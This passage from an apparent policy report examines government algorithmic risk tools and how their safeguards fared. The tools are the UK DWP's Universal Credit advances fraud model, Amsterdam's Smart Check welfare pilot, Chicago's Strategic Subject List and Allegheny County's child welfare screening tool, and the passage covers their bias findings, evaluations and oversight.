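DWP does not appear to have published a second fairness assessment by late 2026. Trendall reported in April that an "effectiveness assessment" would include details of the retraining, and the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) about that assessment is dated 10 July. A retrained model could find more fraud while still flagging older people too often, so measuring its effectiveness is not the same as testing its fairness.

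Parliament has also had difficulty getting figures from DWP. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and at what rates by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model sends requests to caseworkers who decide whether to pay, so the answer may be literally accurate. But it included no figures, even though DWP had published some on age the year before.

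### The four related pilots

DWP also piloted similar models for four other parts of Universal Credit where fraud and error occur: people living together, self-employment, capital (mainly savings) and housing. The Public Law Project objected that DWP was extending this approach before it had concluded that the models were fair.

None of the four pilots had reached full scale by July 2025, when a minister said that the advances model was the only machine learning model in live use at scale, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. DWP does not appear to have published the pilots' results or said whether it stopped them. Without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether DWP held them back because they were inaccurate or unfair, which would mean the safeguards worked, or for another reason, such as a staff shortage or a change in priorities.

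In November 2026 DWP was testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims to check for accuracy. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all decisions. DWP has not said whether the new model developed from any of the four earlier pilots. The consequences could be more serious than with advances, because a review can affect a household's continuing income as well as the timing of a loan. The one-day median delay for advances is therefore little reassurance about the new model.

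DWP at least seems to be starting with a test, as it promised. The National Audit Office found in *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026) that the department has methods for piloting and refining new ideas before scaling them, but could apply good practice more consistently.

### Savings and objections

DWP's main argument is that the alternatives to the model are worse. Doing nothing would lose money to fraud, and checking everyone's evidence before paying, as DWP used to do at face-to-face appointments, would inconvenience over a million people a year. A model that flags the riskiest requests lets most people be paid without an extra check. DWP also credits the model with helping to more than halve fraud on advances.

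The model has directly contributed little to the estimated fall in fraud on advances. DWP estimates that this fraud fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 to between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, though the ranges overlap. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's most senior official (Schofield, 2025), puts the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, or under £1.7 million a year, from about 7,000 requests that caseworkers rejected. Schofield attributes much more of the prevention to DWP's controls as a whole.

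Even the direct savings may be overstated. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* puts them at £4.4 million, or about £630 for each rejected request, which is close to the average advance. DWP therefore seems to count each rejected loan in full as a saving. But an advance is repayable, so wrongly refusing a genuine applicant saves the taxpayer little or nothing.

The model may also deter people from attempting fraud, which would not appear in these figures. DWP has not measured this effect. Schofield said the department has no formal programme of random checks to establish what share of requests are fraudulent. But DWP already sends caseworkers a random sample of requests to monitor the model, and could use it to estimate that share at least roughly.

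Fraud in Universal Credit as a whole is a much larger problem. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) records estimated overpayments of £6.7 billion in 2025–26, or 8.5 percent of spending on the benefit, down from 9.7 percent the year before. Most of the fall came from less fraud over earnings, so it is weak evidence of how a model that checks requests for advances performs.

The NAO has raised concerns about the fairness and transparency of DWP's algorithms. Caroline Selman, a researcher at the Public Law Project, argues that the small savings cast doubt on whether the tool is justified, and has described DWP's approach as "hurt first, fix later". DWP has not said whether the model has saved more than it cost. DWP spent around £70 million on advanced analytics over three years, but that sum covers much more than this model.

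Selman also criticises the limits on disclosure. DWP withheld 17 fields of its transparency record, saying they could help criminals. People who are refused information under freedom of information law can complain to a regulator, but they have no equivalent way to challenge gaps in a transparency record. DWP can more easily justify withholding the details that the model uses to calculate risk than the total number of referrals. Publishing that total, along with the number that caseworkers approved, would give fraudsters almost no help in avoiding detection. It would also let Parliament compare savings of under £1.7 million a year with the number of genuine claimants whose payments DWP delayed to achieve them.

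## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare fraud pilot that was stopped

Amsterdam disclosed far more about its welfare model than DWP did. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to score welfare applications and flag those that needed investigation. It tested the model for bias, ran it on live applications for about three months in 2023, and then cancelled it.

When the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for documents and code in January 2023, the city complied at once. Lighthouse investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and published the findings with them in June 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis, and the MIT Technology Review story also appears as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Privacy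 law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. The staff could not exactly reproduce some of their earlier data, but Lighthouse found the results substantively the same.

### What the model was meant to improve

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Payments may be delayed during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

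Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

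Officials knew such systems could go badly wrong. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. It resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had used an older "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate score for each detail of an application and adds the scores up, so staff can see how much each detail contributed to the total. Applications with a total above 0.56 went for further investigation. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that how the model arrives at each score is still opaque, so an applicant would struggle to challenge a score.

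### The conditions set before the pilot

The model used 15 details, including assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes.

*Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, describes three stages of human review. One enforcement officer would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and someone in another department would decide on the benefit. Staff would also receive training and instructions to guard against trusting the model too much.

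The city carried out privacy and human rights assessments and sought outside advice. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Its comments led the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 the Participation Council called for the experiment to end, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

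The two criteria for judging the pilot were whether the model could assess applicants without bias and whether it detected problem applications better and more fairly than caseworkers. In the register entry, the city promised to decide afterwards whether the new method was "better for Amsterdam citizens". The entry did not specify how large a difference between groups would be acceptable, or how much better than caseworkers the model had to be.

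### Choosing a definition of fairness

The city had to decide what to measure before it could test for bias. Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show that the result depends heavily on this choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
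| Share of flagged applications that it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of sound applications that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but its flags were more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch.

The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is reasonable if the investigation itself is the main harm. But when the model wrongly flags an equal share of each group while flagging one group more often overall, its flags are less reliable for the group it flags less often.

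The figures also imply that reviewers considered about 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. Part of that difference could come from the reviewers' judgment. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. Like DWP's model, Amsterdam's was trained on past staff decisions, drawn from 3,400 investigations.

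### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

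The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. Caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting, which means making some past cases count for more than others during training. An invented example shows the idea. Suppose investigators had found problems in 40 of 100 files from Western nationals and in 60 of 100 from non-Western nationals:

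1. Among the Western files, each of the 40 with problems counts as 1.25 files, and each of the 60 sound ones as 0.83.
2. Among the non-Western files, each of the 60 with problems counts as 0.83 files, and each of the 40 sound ones as 1.25.
3. Both groups now count as 50 problem files and 50 sound ones, so the software has less reason to treat details associated with a non-Western nationality as warning signs.

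The finished model still does not use nationality, but its developers need to know each person's nationality to set the weights.

On the test data, reweighting nearly equalized the rates at which Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged. Internal tests also showed a 20 percent improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. However, the city had not tried to correct other differences. Lighthouse found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown, as had the gap in how reliable flags were for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

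Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials about this kind of problem before the pilot. A model that is fair to migrants on average can still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and the smaller the group, the harder the bias is to detect.

### What happened on live applications

The city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, nearly 1,600 in total. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

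The model failed on both criteria. It was supposed to flag fewer applications than caseworkers usually did but flagged more, and it was no better at finding the ones that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction.

| Who did the screening | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch applicants more often wrongly flagged | Women more often wrongly flagged |
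| First model, on past applications | Non-Dutch applicants about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Men 14% more likely |
| Reweighted model, on test data | Almost no difference | Not corrected |
| Reweighted model, on live applications | Dutch applicants more often wrongly flagged | Women 22% more likely |

Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. A spokesperson confirmed after the investigation came out that the city had not checked for this.

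The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may have played a part in the gender gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. A 22 percent higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 men, and random variation alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men, random variation would produce such a gap about one time in 30. Three months of applications showed that the model was not working as planned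 but were too few to measure its bias precisely.

The accounts differ on how far the pilot allowed the model to be compared with caseworkers. In the Pulitzer Center's version, a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two for bias. The register entry fits Lighthouse's account better, because it describes officers checking applications after the model had labelled them. If Lighthouse is right, the pilot could not properly test whether the model was fairer than caseworkers, which was half of the second criterion.

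### Who stopped it, and why

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He said a few months later that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. According to Meuwese and colleagues, the formal decision not to adopt the model came in early 2024, after the final evaluation.

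The team that ran the pilot wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but he and others did not think this was necessarily a reason to scrap it. Their request had some merit, since the threshold was easy to change and a larger sample would have given a clearer picture of the bias. But more live testing would also have led to more needless investigations, prompted by a model that had just failed on both counts.

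Before the pilot, the criteria were fixed and the developers understood that the project would be cancelled if they could not correct the bias. But nobody had publicly defined how much bias was too much, so the team and Groot Wassink could draw different conclusions from the same results.

The city was still working out its general rules for algorithms at the time. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive's reply to a report by the city's audit office, dates from October, after the pilot but before the announcement. In it, the executive agreed that high-risk algorithms should in future need its approval, and agreed to discuss with the city council how to exclude bias as far as possible. Both steps would have been more useful before the pilot, in which Smart Check scored real applicants.

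Stopping was also fairly cheap. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Together, that was less than a quarter of the savings it had projected for a single year.

### Rotterdam's model ran for four years

Rotterdam used a fraud model from 2017 to 2021 to rank existing welfare recipients for re-examination, whereas Smart Check screened new applicants. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the consultancy Accenture built the model. The model used more than 60 characteristics, including officials' impressions of how assertive a person was, and combined them in a way that was harder to explain than Amsterdam's simple addition.

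Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the city's model in 2021. *Gekleurde technologie* criticises unclear responsibility for the model and warns that a variable for low literacy could produce biased results. The auditors also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods. Rotterdam accepted all six recommendations and, according to Meuwese and colleagues, stopped using the model after public controversy.

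In 2023 Lighthouse found that Rotterdam's model had been biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Reporters obtained key information only because officials sent it by accident. Amsterdam found a comparable problem within months because it had planned to look for one, and a politician then acted on the result.

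### Whether the safeguards succeeded

The city kept its evaluation commitment. It measured what it had promised to measure and used the result to decide whether to continue with the model. The limits on the model's inputs also held throughout the pilot.

The pilot still subjected wrongly flagged applicants to investigations that the city might have avoided. The city had already tested the first model on past applications without consequences for anyone. Testing the reweighted model on new applications, also without consequences, could have revealed the excess flags and the reversed bias before any flag led to a real investigation. Investigators would have had extra work, but only for a few months.

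Critics have a more basic objection, which no bias test could have settled. De Zwart thinks it is wrong to judge citizens by patterns in other people's past behaviour, and says the city used every tool of responsible AI on "fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council had reached a similar view more than a year before the pilot. Consulting the council led to changes in the model, but the council could not stop it, so the consultation protected recipients only as far as officials agreed with the council. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, also asks whether the money would have been better spent on staff to contact people in person.

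Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), an expert committee's advice on the Rotterdam case, takes a middle position between a ban and Amsterdam's approach. It accepts algorithmic profiling for re-examining welfare recipients under strict conditions. Meuwese and colleagues, all affiliated with Algorithm Audit, add that the committee favoured using random samples and manual selection alongside an algorithm. In Amsterdam, a random sample like DWP's could have included cases that caseworkers missed as well as those the model missed.

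Defenders of the project object most strongly to the city's return to its earlier caseworker process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, points out that the city's own analysis had found that process to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers. Returning to caseworkers was still reasonable, because the live model was no better than they were at finding problems and flagged more people. But cancelling Smart Check did nothing to fix the bias that the tests had found in the caseworker process.

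In a 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink told the city council that a new pilot would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias affected whom staff investigated. A second person already checked every decision on an application. Amsterdam had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

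## Chicago's Strategic Subject List: from a few hundred names to a citywide score

The Strategic Subject List estimated people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or attacker. District commanders received 426 names in March 2013, and by July 2018 the Chicago police held scores for 399,412 people. The police had outside researchers evaluate a pilot, but were using the fifth version of the model by the time the results came out, whereas Amsterdam's pilot produced results in time to decide its model's future. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) gives the fullest account of the list's growth and the programme's end in November 2019.

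### How the model scored people

The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, with federal funding. The first version, from August 2012, drew on research showing that people whom police had arrested together with a future homicide victim faced a higher risk themselves. It used only two numbers:

- **First-degree links:** Police arrested Adam and Ben together, and somebody later killed Ben.
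- **Second-degree links:** Police arrested Adam with Carl, and Carl with Ben, whom somebody later killed.

The model added up each person's links over five years, giving recent ones more weight, to estimate the person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. For people with many links, the estimated risk was thousands of times higher than the general public's. The developers considered these estimates unstable and capped the score at "500+".

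Later versions relied mainly on a person's own record. Version 5 used how often someone had been shot or assaulted, their age at their latest arrest, and their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs. It also used gang affiliation, though the police stressed that the model never used the name of a person's gang, or their race, gender or neighbourhood.

Version 5 and its successor also left out some obvious potential victims. People who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because police assigned a permanent identifying number in their records only to people they had arrested. An arrest could raise a person's score even if a court later acquitted them.

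### The pilot in 2013

The pilot's stated aim was to prevent gun violence by directing limited resources to the people most at risk. Headquarters planned to give each of the city's 22 police districts its 20 highest scorers, plus everyone at the score cap. Analysts reviewed the names and made some changes based on what officers already knew.

The police later emphasised the Custom Notification, a service in which officers, community members and social service workers visit a person at home, warn them of the danger they are in, and offer help. But Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, found only one district that made such visits to people on the list during the pilot. They could not determine whether anyone received services as a result.

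Saunders and her colleagues at the research organisation RAND interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district. Headquarters had given the commanders almost no practical instructions. Seven districts sent officers to find people on the list, ten told officers to contact anyone on it they happened to notice, and five did some of both. At management meetings, more than two-thirds of the commanders' presentations did not mention the list. According to Digital Trends, the researchers later said that up to 11 other programmes had been running at the time and that the list "just got lost".

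Enforcement was part of the pilot from the beginning. Headquarters encouraged commanders to use the tougher legal penalties available under its gang strategy, though officers reported using them against very few people. At some meetings, senior officers suggested finding ways to detain people on the list for longer. Preventive services had also been promised, but 21 of the 22 districts had no formal service to offer, so this report counts that safeguard as never having worked during the pilot.

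### What RAND found

The police would not choose at random which high-risk people went on the list, so RAND could not run a randomised trial. It built a comparison group instead:

1. The researchers took 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. Some had scores as high as people on it, because of the district quotas and the analysts' changes.
2. They estimated each person's probability, p, of being on the list, given their age, arrests, police contacts and risk score.
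3. They gave each unlisted person a weight of p ÷ (1 − p). Someone with an 80 percent probability counted as four people, and someone with a 10 percent probability as about a ninth of a person.
4. They compared the two groups over the following year and adjusted for the remaining differences in risk scores and second-degree links.

The weighted comparison group was statistically equivalent to about 273 people. The ranges in this table follow from the study's standard errors.

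| Outcome within a year | Likelihood for listed people, relative to similar unlisted people | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |

RAND found no evidence that the list protected anyone, but its estimates had wide uncertainty ranges, so it could have missed a sizeable benefit or harm. Citywide homicides fell by about four a month after the pilot began, but the researchers found similar falls when they assumed start dates up to six months earlier. The decline had started before the list, so it did not support the police's case.

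Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, so even an intervention that saved all three would have reduced homicides by less than 1 percent.

The finding on arrests is statistically significant but fragile. It rests on nine listed people arrested for shootings, compared with five in the matched group. The study also tested five outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would appear significant by chance.

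Saunders and colleagues considered why being on the list might lead to an arrest. Listed people had more contact with police, but this accounted for almost none of the difference in arrests. The police offered another explanation, that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. The researchers thought this more plausible than police attention provoking more shootings, partly because they found no sign of such an increase in their interviews or in the press. But they had no direct record of officers using the list this way, and they knew the date of the shooting in only five of the nine cases.

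If the explanation is right, the list may have helped police solve shootings. But version 1 estimated the risk of becoming a homicide victim, so officers were treating people as suspects because a model had identified them as potential victims.

### From a list for commanders to a score for every officer

The list's growth before 2018 is hard to trace. Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?* inferred from a May 2016 New York Times article that the list had more than tripled, to about 1,400 names. But in the sentence Upturn quotes, the Times reported only that 1,400 people responsible for much of the violence were on the list, so the full list may have been longer.

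By July 2018 the police had scored everyone arrested at least once in the four years before the calculation, whether or not the arrest was for violence. Part of the increase from 426 to 399,412 came from a change in what the police circulated. The developers had also scored far more than 426 people in 2013, but commanders received only a short list that analysts had checked. All sworn officers could see the later scores on an internal dashboard. The restriction to a short, reviewed list therefore counts as dropped.

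The Office of Inspector General found that the police had used the scores, or allowed their use, for several purposes:

- **Custom Notifications:** The score was one of several factors in choosing whom to visit. Under police rules, a person who had received a visit could face harsher charges after a later arrest.
- **Targeting repeat offenders:** A programme run with prosecutors sought to detain, convict and imprison people whom it considered likely to commit gang violence. A high score was one of ten possible criteria for including someone.
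- **Gang operations:** The police described the list as one of four "technical components" of their gang strategy.
- **Arrest reports:** From March 2015, officers began to mention scores in their accounts of arrests.

The scores were also shared outside the police department. The county sheriff's office had access under a 2015 agreement, prosecutors sometimes received them with case records, and daily briefings to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether a shooting victim or offender had a score. But senior police staff told the Inspector General's investigators that no outside agency could see the scores.

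The Chicago Police Department stated on its website that the last version was used in enforcement decisions "under no circumstance", but its own rules were less clear. In August 2019, seven months after the new version had replaced the old list, the order for the repeat-offender programme still referred to the old one. The order shows what the police permitted but doesn't show how often commanders used the score. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the scores helped identify people for targeted busts.

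Many officers misunderstood what a score meant. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3, and two commanders knew of no formal training. One district commander estimated that about 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed gang membership for only 16.3 percent. An officer who believed that almost everyone with a score was in a gang was more likely to see them as threats than as people who needed protection.

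Moving from services to enforcement also changes how many errors are acceptable. According to the developers, 29 percent of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is far above the rate for the general population, but about 284 of the 400 did not become involved. Offering them unnecessary help would cost some money and might alarm them. Exposing them to closer police attention or harsher charges would be much more serious, as Saunders and colleagues warned in their discussion of false positives.

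### An evaluation of a model no longer in use

The police had replaced the model several times before RAND's results appeared.

| Date | Model | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | Version 1 starts | |
| March 2013 | 426 names go to commanders | One-year follow-up begins |
| March 2014 | | Follow-up ends |
| August 2016 | Version 5 is in use and version 6 in development | RAND's study appears on 12 August; the police reply on 17 August |
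| January 2019 | Version 6 starts | |
| November 2019 | The programme ends | |

The Chicago Police Department's reply, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016), called the findings "outdated". It argued that version 5 was more than three times as accurate as version 1 and that Custom Notifications had since spread to every district. The police accepted that RAND had found no benefit in the first months but correctly pointed out that the study had not assessed the accuracy of the predictions.

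Saunders told Chicago magazine that a better list would probably not change the findings, because officers had not known what to do with it. Later evidence largely supports her. More accurate predictions could have helped police choose whom to visit, but in 2020 the Inspector General was still criticising inadequate training and unclear purposes. RAND's results for version 1 could not show how well version 5 predicted shootings, but its findings about missing instructions remained relevant while officers still lacked them.

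A system that keeps changing can go unevaluated because measuring its effects takes time. Chicago moved from version 1 to version 5 in four years, about one new version a year, while scores in the later versions predicted a person's risk over 18 months. Researchers who waited to see whether a version's predictions came true would typically finish after the police had replaced it. The operator can then dismiss bad results as out of date while using a version that nobody has evaluated. Successive versions of frontier AI models present the same difficulty.

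Freezing the model until a study ends would avoid this, but officers would have to keep using a version that developers already knew how to improve. It would be better for developers to test each new version's accuracy quickly on past records, while researchers spend longer studying what officers do with the scores and what happens to the people scored. If the police change what the scores are used for or who can see them, the earlier results no longer apply to the programme, even if the model is the same.

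Rapid change explains only part of Chicago's failure to evaluate later versions of the list. The police did not update the scores between August 2016, when they replied to RAND, and January 2019. That was long enough to follow people for the full 18 months and then spend about 11 months on analysis. Neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5, even though federal funding from 2015 was partly for evaluating versions 5 and 6. The evaluation commitment counts as weakened because the police arranged a serious study of the pilot but expanded without waiting for the result or evaluating the version they expanded.

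The long gap also made the scores unreliable. The August 2016 scores covered an 18-month period that had ended by February 2018, but officers could still see them. London's police, in contrast, must delete each facial recognition watchlist after use.

The police also publicised figures that nobody outside the department had checked. According to a commentary in the AI Incident Database, they claimed that three out of four shooting victims in 2016 were on the list. That figure means little without knowing how many people were on the list. In RAND's data, 79 percent of homicide victims had a criminal history, so a list of everyone with a criminal history would have included about as many victims without predicting anything.

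### How the programme ended

The police told the Inspector General in August 2019 that they intended to close the programme, and did so on 1 November. Explanations of the decision differ. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), a workshop summary, notes that use of the list ended after the Inspector General's investigation. That investigation was under way when the police made their decision and may have influenced them, but its report did not appear until January 2020. The federal grants, worth $3.8 million, ran out on 30 September 2019. The police had no plan to pay for the model afterwards and had not obtained the algorithm from its developers.

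The grant therefore worked much like the end date in France's camera law, although nobody had designed it as a safeguard. It forced the police to find new money or stop, but it did not require a public debate on whether the list worked. The list was also hard for the public to examine while it was in use. The Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version only after a long legal fight, and reported in 2017 that it included people never charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession.

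The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, responded that the police should never have used the databases, citing public criticism and a study that found them ineffective. That study, by RAND, covered only the pilot. But the police were responsible for showing that the later versions worked before giving every officer access.

Hollywood (2024), in *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, defends the programme against the charge that it punished people for crimes they had not committed. He argues that the models mostly predicted who would become a victim, and that poor communication led to unnecessary public fear. But he agrees that the models were "operationally unsuitable". People can be at risk of being shot for very different reasons, and an officer cannot tell from a score alone how to help. For the last version, the police never settled on an intervention that RAND could test. They stopped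 the work and asked RAND to assess their district crime centres instead. RAND's report on the centres, *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (2019), came out a month after the programme closed.

Custom Notifications continued without the scores, and the harsher charging rules could still apply to people police selected in other ways. Such visits may be worthwhile if the police and their partners plan them properly. At the National Academies workshop, the criminologist Thomas Abt described a review of 24 studies of focused deterrence, which combines warnings from police with offers of help from community groups. Nineteen of the studies found noteworthy reductions in crime.

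A later Chicago project separates the services from the police. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *SPRA Research Brief* (2021) describes a risk assessment that also uses police data to predict involvement in gun violence over 18 months. It can include victims whom police have never arrested. The Crime Lab shares the predictions only with community groups that work to prevent gun violence, so officers cannot use them to look for suspects. The tool still depends on police records, so errors and uneven enforcement in those records can affect who gets help.

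## Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool: limits on use and human override

Since August 2016, child welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. The county promised to use the tool's risk score only for that decision, to keep it from investigators and courts, to let supervisors overrule it, and to publish independent evaluations. The county has mostly kept these promises, but it has also built a second model, which scores the families of newborns.

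### From a phone call to a score

State law requires the county to investigate the gravest allegations, such as physical or sexual abuse. For other reports, including most alleged neglect, county staff choose whether to investigate. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Staff handle them as follows:

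1. A call screener records the allegation and identifies the children and adults involved.
2. The software looks these people up in linked county records, including child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and mental health records.
3. For each child, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years, and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. Each point represents 5 percent of the reports used to build the model, so a 20 means the highest-risk 5 percent.
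4. The screener sees the highest score of any child on the report or, for some very high or low scores, a recommendation instead of a number.
5. A supervisor decides whether to investigate.

Screeners could already look at the records, but had trouble making sense of so many during a call. Before 2016, they screened out about one in four of the children the model would have rated highest risk, and investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases. Of the highest-risk children the county did investigate, about half entered foster care within two years, compared with 1 percent in the lowest-risk cases.

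### The launch conditions today

The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use. The most detailed recent account of its rules is in a paper by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) on research into such tools.

| Condition at launch | Latest evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the score only to screen calls | The 2024 paper describes no other use | Apparently kept |
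| Investigators and courts do not see the score | Investigators and caseworkers never see it, according to the 2024 paper; the rule on courts appears in the 2019 document | Kept for investigators; no recent evidence on courts |
| Supervisors can overrule the tool | They do so regularly, but default recommendations now cover more cases | Kept |
| An ethics review comes first | Two outside ethicists finished theirs before launch | Kept |
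| Independent researchers evaluate the tool and the county publishes the results | The county has published one evaluation of the rollout and two of the tool's effects | Kept |

The county came closest to abandoning the first condition. In 2019 it said it would explore giving the score to managers and supervisors of investigations, using it to choose cases for quality checks, or replacing a state-required risk assessment with it. Its reason was that too many high-risk cases still got no services or the wrong priority. According to the 2024 paper, investigators do not see the score, but it is unclear from the paper whether the county adopted it for quality checks.

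The restriction keeps a high score from prejudicing an investigator, but parents cannot see the score either. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* describes a different plan in Larimer County, Colorado, where a manager thought it unethical to withhold scores from families.

Supervisors can still overrule the tool, but the county has changed the default that applies if they don't. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the version introduced in late 2018. Its default was to investigate if the score was 18 or more and a child under 16 was involved, and not to investigate if the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12. By 2024, the county had extended the default of not investigating to scores up to 12 if every child was at least seven. A report about a nine-year-old with a score of 12 would have received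 no recommendation in 2019, but the software now recommends closing it without an investigation.

The original low-risk rule covered 4 percent of reports and the high-risk rule 24 percent. The county has not published what share of reports the wider low-risk rule covers, or how often supervisors now overrule it. Under the first version of the tool, from 2016 to 2018, staff investigated only 61 percent of the reports it labelled "mandatory" to investigate. The county thought this was too low and said in 2019 that it was considering a stronger approach.

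Human review also depends on having enough staff. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, far longer than the 72 seconds per case in the hypothetical office. But in late 2017, when staff were absent and calls had increased, screeners began sorting reports by how serious they sounded before running the score. A week or two later, some of the reports they had set aside as minor turned out to have high scores. The county had no monitoring that would have caught this, and says it found the problem partly by luck. It has since added a system that tracks how long each report waits.

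The county made an unusually firm commitment to evaluation. It sought evaluators in 2015, before launch, and spent $405,424 on them, about a third of the tool's initial cost of $1.19 million. The tool seems to have had only one ethics review, in which Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill found it appropriate mainly because it was more accurate than earlier practice. The county lists no later review, although it has rebuilt the model at least twice.

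### Whether workers notice a wrong score

A technical fault let researchers test human review. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the software could overlook part of a family's history and display the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced in 11,802 reports left to staff discretion.

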